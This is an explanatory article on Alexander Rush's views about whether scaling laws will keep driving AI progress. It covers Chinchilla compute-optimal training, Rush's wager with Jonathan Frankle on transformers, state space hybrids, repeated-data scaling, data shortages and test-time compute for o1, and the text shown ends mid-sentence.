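# Alexander Rush on whether scaling laws will continue to drive AI progress

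## Scaling laws and Rush's early view of them, 2020 to 2022

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that predict how much a language model improves as its developers make it larger, train it on more text or use more computation. AI developers have used them since 2020 to plan ever larger models, and researchers disagree about how much further this approach can improve models. Alexander Rush, a computer scientist who goes by Sasha, has worked on that question. Rush does not appear to have put a date or a number on the end of scaling. The closest thing to such a prediction is a public wager about the design of language models, which comes due on 1 January 2027. The other sources for Rush's views are talks, interviews and papers.

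Rush's field is natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Many programmers know Rush from *The Annotated Transformer*, a blog post that alternates explanation of the 2017 transformer paper with working code. The transformer is the neural network design behind most large language models since then. According to Rush's homepage, Rush was a professor from 2016 to 2026, first at Harvard and then at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's New York City campus. From 2019 to 2024, Rush was also a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that builds open-source machine learning software. Hugging Face ran BigScience, a project with about a thousand participants worldwide that produced BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Rush later joined Cursor, which makes a coding tool.

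### Pretraining and the scaling formula

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make that token slightly more probable. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the predictions become quite good. The loss is the average error in these predictions, so lower is better.

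In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's loss falls along a power law as its number of parameters grows, which means that every tenfold increase in parameters shrinks the loss by the same factor. A developer can therefore train a series of small models and use the trend in their losses to estimate the loss of a much larger one. Returns diminish from the start, because each further reduction by that factor takes ten times as many parameters as the last.

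At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, turned this into a question about budgets. A developer usually knows in advance how many chips are available and for how long. Given that fixed amount of compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training), how large should the model be, and how many tokens should it read? The team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with this formula:

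L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other five values come from the experiments. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, because a sentence can continue in many reasonable ways and no amount of scaling makes text fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a limited number of parameters. If α were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would roughly halve this penalty. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited sample of text for a limited number of steps.

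The penalties for model size and data are added together, so enlarging only the model eventually helps very little because the data penalty stays the same. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute C is roughly 6ND, and for a fixed C a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The best split is where a slightly larger model would lower the size penalty by exactly as much as the lost tokens would raise the data penalty, which happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The best model size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow with the square root of compute.

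The experiments gave results close to that. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the split in three ways. The first took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute across all training runs, and gave exponents of 0.50 for parameters and 0.50 for tokens. The second varied the model size within each of nine fixed compute budgets to find the size with the lowest loss, and gave 0.49 and 0.51. The third fitted the formula itself, and gave 0.46 and 0.54. These estimates imply that model size and data should grow at about the same rate as compute increases.

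Kaplan's team had instead recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice, and several of the biggest models of 2020 to 2022 were trained on about 300 billion tokens each, whatever their size. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. Training works best when the learning rate falls as the data runs out. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every run and measured the loss partway through, which overstates the loss that a shorter, properly scheduled run would reach. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

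The DeepMind team then tested its analysis against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. The analysis predicted that a model about four times smaller, trained on about four times as much text, would perform better for the same compute. The team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam spanning many academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. The test compared only one pair of full-size models, but the team made its prediction before training Chinchilla, which makes the result better evidence than another curve fitted after the fact.

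With 100 times Chinchilla's compute, a developer following the equal split would use 10 times the parameters and 10 times the tokens, because the square root of 100 is 10. For comparison, the last row below applies Kaplan's ratio twice from the same starting point.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |
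| 100 times Chinchilla's compute, equal split | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's compute, Kaplan's ratio | 2.1 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 5.8 × 10^25 |

The 14 trillion figure is rough because it extends the curve far past the largest model in the fit, and the exponents from the third method give a figure closer to 17 trillion. Still, the newer advice clearly requires more text. A hundredfold increase in compute needs ten times as much, compared with about three times under the older advice. Developers can buy more chips, but they can't buy ten times as much good human writing, so compute-optimal training makes data scarce much sooner.

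In practice, developers can use even more text, because compute-optimal training counts only the compute used to train the model and ignores the compute used to run it afterwards. In Latent Space's *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*, a podcast from May 2023, Abhinav Venigalla of the model-training company MosaicML described a model with 7 billion parameters. The Chinchilla recipe called for about 140 billion tokens, but MosaicML used a trillion, about seven times as many, because people wanted a small model that they could run cheaply at home.

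The formula has two limits that matter for any forecast. It assumes that the model never trains on the same text twice, and Rush and several co-authors later fitted a different law for repeated text. It also predicts only loss, not whether a model can write a working program or prove a theorem, although models with lower loss have generally been more useful.

### The October 2022 interview

Rush discussed scaling in the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode* (2022), an interview with Chris Potts of Stanford dated 4 October 2022, about six months after the Chinchilla paper came out. Rush remarked that every NLP talk now began with the same graph of parameter counts rising on a logarithmic scale, and that there was a question of "whether this just will keep on moving to the right". Rush was sure that the next couple of years would add more points to the graph, and thought the open question was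 who would be able to keep up. Google's PaLM, which was closed to outsiders, seemed to Rush to behave in ways "noticeably more wild even than GPT-3", and Rush wondered whether some organization would have to train the next bigger open model every year in response.

Potts brought up data, saying that parameter count was only one axis and that models like GPT-3 were undertrained for their size. Rush agreed and added that this made large models harder to reproduce, because a group would now need both very large datasets "of super high quality" and the compute to train on them. Rush was talking about replication, in particular whether universities and open projects could follow the big companies. Neither speaker predicted in this exchange that text would run out or that larger models would stop improving.

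Rush had recent experience with BLOOM, for which the BigScience group had written a proposal to the French government and won access to a large supercomputer for about a year. Rush described the money involved as a lot but "not an intractable amount". Much of the work was getting people together to choose a model and to gather and check the data. Rush thought academics might not be able to train models of that size alone, and that it was important for someone other than large companies to do it.

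In the interview, Rush was also somewhat cool toward the transformer itself, and complained of talks that credit its design with something like human attention. The transformer consists largely of matrix multiplications, which modern chips perform extremely fast. Rush said it would be "a real coincidence" if the architecture that runs fastest on current hardware were also the smartest one. On this view, the transformer won because it was the easiest architecture to scale, and a better design could exist that nobody has yet scaled. But Rush admitted that the change in what these models could do had challenged "a lot of my priors".

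### The wager with Jonathan Frankle

That doubt about the transformer is the background to Rush's bet with Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist of MosaicML and about to become a professor at Harvard. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on the bet, reproduces the proposition, which is that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" will still have the best results on most NLP benchmarks. Frankle took "Yes" and Rush took "No".

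Rush gave Potts two reasons for the choice. The first was S4, a new kind of model that Albert Gu had worked on, which had a very different design and was doing well on some tasks. The second came from preparing a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years. Rush found that almost nothing important had. Progress had come from datasets, pretraining and various extensions, and code from 2017 still looked much like the current version. The open question was whether that would hold for another five years. Rush wanted to believe that someone in a lab with a small budget could come up with something radically new, and called the wager a matter of "being an optimist about the exploration process of science".

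In the same conversation Rush said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." His reasons had more to do with how organizations behave than with the merits of any design. To train a very large model, a developer has to plan years ahead, collect the compute and build the software, and with that much at stake few will risk a major change of architecture. Chip makers also build for the transformer because it works now, and the speed it gains makes alternatives harder to try. Rush thought this was probably bad in the long run but perhaps also the fastest way to larger models in the short run. Potts pointed out that cheaper training would leave more room for exploration and might help Rush win the bet. Rush agreed that the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language.

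On this reading, the expected loss is the closest Rush came in 2022 to a forecast about scaling. Rush expected developers to keep building larger versions of their existing models, and expected the expense to discourage them from changing the design.

In support of his case, Frankle argued in the Gradient Dissent podcast episode *Jonathan Frankle* that convolutional networks, the older design for images, and recurrent networks had both lasted a very long time, and that good design insights are hard to come by. Attention, the operation at the transformer's core, also uses little compute compared with the other layers of a very large model, so there was little pressure to replace it. In May 2023 Frankle told Latent Space, "I can't wait to collect from Sasha on that bet." Venigalla, also a guest, thought much would depend on what counts as attention. Frankle partly conceded the point, joking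 that even a plain fully connected network is a transformer with very simple attention.

Rush kept working on alternatives to attention. The abstract of his 2023 MLSys talk, *Do we need Attention?*, refers to an "off-hand wager" and describes whether attention is central to the success of pretraining as still an open question. The outline of his 2024 episode of The Gradient Podcast, *Sasha Rush*, lists this work under "5% bets", which suggests a long shot worth taking.

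### State space models and hybrids

The alternatives Rush had in mind are state space models, the family that includes S4. The difference lies in memory. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. A state space model keeps only a summary of fixed size, called the hidden state, and updates it with each token. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, an essay by Gu, writes the update like this:

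h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

The model then reads its output from the updated state:

y_t = C_t^T h_t

At step t, x_t is the new input, h_t the hidden state and y_t the output. A_t sets how much of the previous hidden state the model keeps, B_t how the new input enters it, and C_t what the model reads out from it. These letters are unrelated to those in the scaling formula. Each step takes the same amount of computation, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the text.

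Older recurrent networks worked in a similar way but were slow to train, because each step had to wait for the one before. S4 avoided this delay by rewriting the whole sequence of updates as a single operation that chips can run in parallel, as Dan Fu of Together AI explained in a talk published by Latent Space (2024). In the early versions, A, B and C stayed the same at every step. That suits audio, but language requires a model to keep some information and discard the rest. Mamba, a successor from December 2023, lets the values depend on the input, which brought the approach close to transformers' performance on language.

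A state space model's fixed summary loses detail. Gu says that a transformer is like a database and a state space model is more like a brain, and that a state space model cannot read a phone book once and then recite it. Mixing the two kinds of layer works better than using either alone. Goomba Lab reports that dozens of research groups have found the best ratio to be between about three and ten state space layers for every attention layer. Gu helped invent these models and is not a neutral source, but many separate teams have found that hybrids work better.

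Rush's group developed MambaByte, which applies Mamba to raw bytes, roughly single characters, instead of tokens. When Gu's lab repeated the experiment, the state space model beat a transformer trained on the same data with twice the compute. On ordinary tokens, the two would perform equally well or the transformer would do slightly better, so the state space model's advantage depends a good deal on whether the text is split into bytes or tokens.

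The most useful recent test is Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. It is nearly identical to Ai2's earlier Olmo 3, except that three out of every four layers are recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the release, reports in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* (March 2026) that pretraining was about twice as efficient as for Olmo 3, and that in smaller experiments the hybrid's lead held as models and compute grew. Ai2 adds that the two models trained at about the same speed, so the gain seems to come from the design. This matters for the larger question about scaling because a design that lets a model learn more from each token shifts the scaling curve itself, which is most useful when new text is hard to find.

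The later stages of training went less well. With the Olmo 3 recipe, the hybrid improved on tests of knowledge but got worse at extended reasoning. Immature software also eliminated the expected savings, and even made reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) take more compute for the hybrid than for the ordinary model. Lambert considers these problems solvable. Rush had expected problems like these to protect the transformer from being replaced.

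### Where the wager stands in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the wager has less than a month to run, and Frankle looks likely to win. In June, the newsletter article *Transformers or Not?* (TheSequence, 2026) still called the transformer the reference architecture for serious AI, on the grounds that it has "the best scaling story". There are now many challengers. *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) surveys them, and by March 2026 Interconnects had listed hybrids from Qwen, Kimi, Nvidia and IBM among models with public weights. But these hybrids keep some attention layers, so the outcome may depend on a definition that the two sides never settled.

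In his one partial ruling, reported by a commenter on Manifold, Rush said that a mixture of experts counts as a transformer as long as its experts are transformers. Such models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Someone also asked about Jamba, a hybrid of transformer and Mamba layers, but neither bettor gave a ruling in the thread. When Potts asked Rush in 2022 whether any model with the transformer's form of attention would make him lose the bet, Rush replied, "we'd have to figure it out".

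The phrase "Transformer-like" seems to favour Frankle. A hybrid still uses attention and predicts the next token in much the same framework, and if hybrids count as Transformer-like, Rush has almost no way to win. If they do not count, someone would have to know the architecture of the best models, which the companies behind the leading closed models do not generally publish. Lambert put the chance that one of the three frontier closed models has recurrent layers at "around a coin flip", which he called a total guess. Even if one does, Rush could win only if that model also led on most benchmarks.

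Forecasters lean the same way. Manifold gave "Yes" a 64% chance in a copy from April 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 19 people put a nearly identical question at 98% in a copy from November 2025. That question had opened in May 2024. Both crowds are small, and some of the gap may come from uncertainty over how the bettors will treat hybrids. One Manifold trader gave up on "No" because they expected researchers to mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning. Rush's own work has moved in that direction too. Rush's homepage now describes research on post-training, the stages after pretraining, for AI systems that write code.

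## How far repeated data can stretch pretraining

When new text runs short, the simplest remedy is to train on the same text again. In May 2023, Rush and eight co-authors, with Niklas Muennighoff of Hugging Face as first author, tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They compared each extra epoch (a full pass through the training data) with the same amount of new text.

Under the Chinchilla recipe, a model with 530 billion parameters, the size of the largest models at the time, would need 11 trillion tokens, or more than 30 terabytes of text. Most languages have several orders of magnitude less text available. Yet most developers of large models trained on their data only once, and some researchers advised against repeating data at all. One exception was Galactica, a scientific model from Meta, which went through its data 4.25 times and kept improving. But its developers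 had no matching model trained on fresh text, so it was hard to tell how much the repetition had hurt performance.

### The experiments

The team trained more than 400 transformers, mostly on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. The largest had nearly 9 billion parameters, the longest runs covered 900 billion tokens, and some models trained on the same data up to 1,500 times.

In one set of runs, the team held model size and compute fixed and varied only how much of the text was unique. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. Repeating data for up to about four passes also made no significant difference to how smaller models performed on 19 language tasks. With more passes the gap widened, and in training with 44 passes the loss began to rise partway through.

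In another set of experiments, the team fixed the amount of unique text and kept adding compute. With 100 million tokens, the best results came with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as the one-epoch optimum. This took about 7,000 times the compute and cut the loss by more than half, so a single pass leaves a lot unlearned.

### What a repeated token is worth

The revised law replaces D, the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula, with D', the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The team assumed that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction δ less than the one before. For U unique tokens, the total is then a geometric series:

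D' = U + (1−δ)U + (1−δ)²U + …

If R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* stands for (1−δ)/δ, the sum is close to

D' = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Fitting this to 182 runs gave an R* of 15.39, so each repetition is worth about 6% less than the last. D' is close to the total number of tokens processed when R is small, then levels off at U(1 + R*) as R grows and the exponential term approaches zero.

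| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective data D' | Added by the last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1U | 1U | 1U |
| 2 | 2U | 1.97U | 0.97U |
| 4 | 4U | 3.73U | 0.85U |
| 8 | 8U | 6.62U | 0.66U |
| 16 | 16U | 10.58U | 0.39U |
| 40 | 40U | 15.17U | 0.08U |
| No limit | No limit | 16.39U | 0 |

Training on a dataset for four epochs is worth about 7% less than training once on four times as much fresh text. The loss rises by a smaller percentage, because the data penalty in the fitted law changes only with the 0.353 power of D'. Losing 7% of the data raises that penalty by about 2.5%, and for a large model the penalty is a small part of the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that repetition brings meaningful gains up to about 16 epochs and very little after that.

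The ceiling of 16.4U is less certain than the four-epoch result. It follows from the formula, in which loss can level off but never rise. In real runs, loss did rise after too many epochs, and the team left most of those runs out of the fit. They argued that a developer can stop training in time, and that better regularization (settings that discourage a model from memorizing its training text) would probably prevent the damage. Even without those runs, the law explained 78% of the variation in loss, compared with 14% for a law that counts repeated tokens as fresh.

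### More epochs or more parameters

A model can also be too large for its data. A model with ten billion parameters can't learn anything from a single token that one with a billion would miss. The 2023 law therefore discounts excess parameters in the same way as repeated tokens. For a given amount of unique text there is a compute-optimal model size, and parameters beyond that size count for less and less. The fitted constant was 5.3 for excess parameters and 15.4 for repeated data, so excess parameters lose value about three times as fast as repeated tokens.

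This changes how a developer should spend extra compute. At first, added parameters and added epochs are equally useful, and the best split is the same as Chinchilla's. Once the model is several times larger than the one-epoch optimum, another epoch helps more than a proportional increase in parameters, so most new compute should go to epochs. When the team tested this with 25 billion unique tokens, the model size they chose using their law had 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla choice and reached a lower loss for the same compute. By the same reasoning, they thought Galactica's largest version should have had about 40 billion parameters instead of 120 billion and been trained for nearly 13 epochs.

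This part of the paper has not held up well. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2023 runs and found that Muennighoff's team had fitted the basic Chinchilla constants to DeepMind's data points instead of their own runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among the single-epoch runs, where repetition plays no part. When Lovelace's team refitted them to the single-epoch runs, the figure rose to 99%, and the constant for excess parameters rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, which amounts to no discount. The new fit favours larger models and fewer epochs, the reverse of the 2023 advice.

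Their new training runs supported the same conclusion. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, the optimum under the 2023 form of the law was 950 million parameters and 7 epochs. Using Lovelace's law instead, which gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, lowered perplexity (a measure calculated from the loss) from 19.3 to 17.7. The 2023 result with the smaller model is still evidence for the opposite conclusion, but it compares only one pair of models.

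The exact split of compute between model size and epochs may not matter much until the data are nearly used up. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that, for a fixed pool of text, it is best to increase model size and epochs in roughly equal shares. Ignoring the penalty for repetition when choosing the split made almost no difference to their predicted loss until more compute stopped helping.

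### Code, filters and the authors' conclusion

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried to get more training data by replacing part of the text with Python code. They found that code could make up half of the data with no loss of performance on natural-language tasks. Two tasks, one of them a reasoning test, improved as soon as the mix included any code. The researchers suggested that code might teach a model to keep track of changing information over long passages.

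Developers usually filter web text heavily, so relaxing the filters is another way to get more of it. Removing duplicated passages did not improve results on the team's tests, which suggests that developers short of text could skip that step. Results did improve when the team kept only the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia could predict best, even though training then required almost two passes through the remaining text. The team recommended filtering only noisy datasets and otherwise combining code with repetition. Doubling the data with code and training for four epochs gives eight times as many tokens, which the team expected to be about as good as eight times as much unique data.

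That estimate now looks optimistic for the code half. Chai and Xiong found that code tolerates less repetition than prose, probably because code is more predictable. In one test with very little data per parameter, the best number of epochs was about four for web text and about three or fewer for code. Training on code for twelve epochs gave a worse model than training for one.

The 2023 paper concluded that scaling laws still hold when data are repeated, with diminishing returns, but that "there are limits on the scaling horizon". Rush presented the work in an online talk in February 2024. The abstract, in UC San Diego's *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Model* (2024), says the amount of text on the internet "may soon" limit training datasets, but gives no date. The journal version by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) kept both main claims, that training on the same data for four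 epochs does almost no harm and that with more repetition the value of adding compute eventually falls to zero.

### When the text runs out

The best-known forecasts come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, November 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026. The group later postponed that date. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would be using all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if they train small models on unusually large amounts of text. In September 2026, Chai and Xiong cited the 2024 paper as evidence that text is growing more slowly than developers' need for it.

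Epoch's figure of 300 trillion already allows for repetition, so multiplying it by four or sixteen would count repetition twice. But the 2023 law can help estimate how long repetition could delay a shortage. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts growth at about fourfold a year for pretraining compute and 3% a year for web text. With Chinchilla's equal split, four times the compute requires twice the text. At that rate, four epochs would cover about two years of growth after unique text first fell short, and sixteen would cover about three and a half. Even the ceiling of 16.4U would last only a little over four years. This calculation is rough and would change if compute grew more slowly or developers moved away from the equal split, but it suggests that repetition alone can postpone a shortage by years but not decades.

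### Overfitting and stronger regularization

Later work supports the four-epoch result but casts doubt on the ceiling. Chai and Xiong directly compared models trained on repeated text with models trained on fresh text. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as new data. At about 20 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio, training for four epochs was only slightly worse than using new data, consistent with the 2023 result.

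After that, though, the value of repeated tokens fell faster than the 2023 law predicts. They were worth on average half as much as fresh ones after about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter, whereas the 2023 law predicts about 25 epochs. With one billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs also fell as model size grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion.

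Lovelace and colleagues proposed a formula that allows for this. In its simplest form, it counts repeated tokens as fully useful and adds a separate penalty for overfitting, which is when a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting new text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1+R))^β + P·R·N/U

P is a fitted constant. The last term grows with every repetition, and faster when the model has more parameters per unique token. Eventually it outweighs the benefit of further training and the loss rises. This formula explained 95% of the variation in their repeated-data runs, compared with 58% for the 2023 law. They also refitted the 2023 law to several sets of runs and got values of R* from about 8 to 39, so 15.4 seems specific to one setup. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) also presents a law that allows for overfitting. It matches the Chinchilla recommendation when data are free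 and favours smaller datasets and more epochs as data become expensive.

Weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training, strongly affects how soon overfitting sets in. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so the limits they found may be stricter than those developers would face in practice. Lovelace's team found that raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength cut P by about 70%.

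Kim's team asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With the usual settings, the loss got no lower than 3.75 before overfitting set in. With weight decay up to about 30 times the usual strength, the loss kept falling as the models grew, toward an estimated limit of 3.43. This supports the 2023 paper's guess that better regularization would prevent the damage from excess parameters. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, called an ensemble, lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much data to match that. That figure is extrapolated to infinitely many, infinitely large models, but an actual ensemble of five models did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much data.

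An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, so the team trained a single small model on text that an ensemble of eight models had generated. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of the size. The technique comes from a 2016 paper by Yoon Kim and Rush.

The usual method in this comparison already repeated data, so the fivefold gain is in addition to any gain from repetition. By the same rough calculation as before, it would be worth another two and a half years. The main doubt is whether the gain would hold at larger scale. Kim's team found similar gains at every size they tested, up to 1.6 billion tokens, but frontier developers train on thousands of times as much.

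### Diffusion language models

The models above predict text from left to right. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens, using the words on both sides. The hidden tokens change each epoch, so the model gets a somewhat different task from the same text.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, fitted the 2023 formula to diffusion models and got an R* of about 500. For these models, repeated data stayed almost as good as fresh data for up to 100 epochs. With 100 million unique tokens, the ordinary models did best at 50 epochs, while the diffusion models were still improving at 500. But earlier studies with fresh data found that diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute to match an ordinary model, so the high R* helps only a developer with a lot of spare compute and very little text.

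Prabhudesai's experiments used at most 100 million unique tokens, but there is some evidence at larger scale. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 96 billion tokens in total and found that diffusion models got only slightly worse when the unique text shrank from 96 billion tokens to half a billion.

Developers may not need diffusion to get this benefit. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that ordinary models do as well or better when their training includes similar random noise and weight decay. If that is right, the 2023 value of R* reflects how developers usually train transformers, and they could raise R* without giving up left-to-right prediction.

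### Synthetic data

Another option is to have a language model write new training text. Most commonly, the model rewrites existing web pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two versions, one that turns a page into clear, encyclopedia-style prose and another that turns it into questions and answers. Researchers already do this on a large scale. For example, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduces a rewritten dataset of 486 billion tokens.

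Rewriting can be a misleading test of data limits because the rewriting model may have learned from far more text than the experiment allows. SynPro, a method from *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), is more informative because it does not rely on copying a stronger model's knowledge. It produced 5.2 times as many effective tokens as plain repetition of the same text, and three times as many as the best earlier rewriting method. The 5.2-fold gain is close to what Kim's team estimated for regularization and ensembles. Multiplying the two gains could overstate their combined effect, because both methods may extract the same information that ordinary training misses.

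## Spending compute on the answer: Rush's 2024 talk on o1 and what followed

Developers can get more out of pretraining by repeating text or using synthetic text. They can also spend more compute each time a model answers a question, which takes no new text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought (its intermediate reasoning steps) before answering. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1. Late that year Rush gave a talk on how OpenAI might have done it, *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, which he prepared with Daniel Ritter.

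Like the NLP talks Rush had described in 2022, this one began with a graph about model size. The graph, from the 2020 GPT-3 paper, shows that larger models do better. Rush followed it with a new graph from the o1 announcement, which shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, rising with test-time compute, the compute a model uses while working on an answer.

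Rush then quoted "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argues that building human knowledge into AI systems helps for a while and then holds them back, and that breakthroughs come from putting more computation into search and learning. Language models had been improving through learning for years, and o1 suggested that search could now help too. On *awesome-o1*, the bibliography page for the talk, Rush reproduces OpenAI's statement that o1 improved both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. OpenAI added that the limits on this approach are quite different from those on pretraining. If that is right, a shortage of text alone would not stop progress.

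### Trading training for search

Rush illustrated the trade-off between training compute and test-time compute with a study of Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks by having them play against themselves, using DeepMind's AlphaZero method. An AlphaZero program explores a tree of possible continuations before each move, and Jones could change the size of that tree after training. On a 9×9 board, a network trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the test-time compute. These savings continued until the tree had shrunk to a single position.

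Jones had expected test-time compute to be much cheaper than training compute and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones thought this was probably because search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. Training is done once, but search is repeated at every move, so extra training makes more sense for a model that millions of people use, and extra search for a few very hard problems.

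Hex has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can always tell whether a line of play succeeded. Most questions people ask a language model have no such test, and much of Rush's talk was about what could serve as one.

### Sampling, voting and verifiers

Rush and Ritter call the problem x, the chain of thought z and the final answer y. The probability that a model gives a particular answer is then

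p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The sum covers every chain of thought the model might write, which is too many to calculate. In practice, the model writes one chain at a time, choosing each token at random according to its probabilities. Writing longer chains, or several chains for the same problem, uses more test-time compute.

With several chains, the developer needs a way to choose between their answers. A majority vote takes the most common one. Best-of-N uses a verifier, a program or model that judges whether an answer is correct, to pick the best of N attempts. Some verifiers are simple, automatic programs that compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against a set of tests. Rush assumed that OpenAI had automatic verifiers only during training, because someone with a new question does not usually have the answer to check against.

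Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of N attempts is correct is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 65% for 10 attempts and 99.5% for 50. But a majority vote may not select the correct answer. If the same wrong answer appears in 30% of attempts, taking more votes makes it more likely to win. According to Stanford's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on a talk by Noam Brown of OpenAI, majority voting stops improving before 100 samples.

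A perfect verifier would pick a correct answer whenever one of the attempts was correct. A learned verifier makes mistakes, and best-of-N tends to select the wrong answers it scores too highly. In a hypothetical case, one attempt in a thousand is a wrong solution that the verifier scores above any correct one. Such a solution is unlikely to appear in ten attempts, but it will probably appear in a thousand, and best-of-N will then select it. The table gives the chance of selecting a correct answer in this case.

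| Attempts | Perfect verifier | Learned verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 65% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 95% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 37% |

Rush described the same problem in the talk. According to *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling (o1)*, Deciphr AI's machine-made notes on the video, he explained that a learned verifier sometimes "gets confused" by crazy solutions. Results can also level off or get worse with more samples, according to the notes. The method for choosing among the results therefore limits how much extra compute at test time can help.

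### Four explanations of o1

Rush and Ritter worked from OpenAI's announcement, published papers, conversations with researchers and rumours on social media. In the announcement, OpenAI mentioned reinforcement learning, which suggested that the training signal came from problems with checkable answers, and called the training "data-efficient", which suggested a limited set of problems. In OpenAI's sample transcripts, o1 made outlines, planned, gave up on one approach to try another and questioned its own ideas. This looked like search within a single stream of text. Rush assumed that a single model had learned these behaviours without copying them from human experts, and considered four ways it could have done so.

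The simplest was guess and check. The model writes many chains of thought for each problem, the training program keeps those that reach a correct answer, and the model trains on them as if they were ordinary text. The improved model then repeats the process. Researchers have used versions of this since at least 1995. Rush liked how simple it was and how easily it scaled, and earlier papers had reported good results. But there was no evidence that it would teach a model to plan or to correct itself, and it is an inefficient way to search. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has to write about 10,000 chains to get one useful example.

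Process rewards give the model feedback on each step, before it reaches a final answer. To judge a partial solution, a developer can have the model complete it several times and count the correct completions. If six of eight are correct, the partial solution scores 0.75. Because this takes a lot of compute, developers usually train another model to predict the score. That model can also be a language model that writes out its judgement, so one model could both solve the problem and judge the steps in a single chain of thought. This might explain why o1 wrote "Is that a good explanation? Hmm." in one of OpenAI's examples. Earlier work had shown that step-by-step guidance was effective, and judging steps avoids some of the difficulty of judging whole solutions. Rush was less sure that this approach would be enough to produce planning, and OpenAI would still have had to combine the solver and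 the judge.

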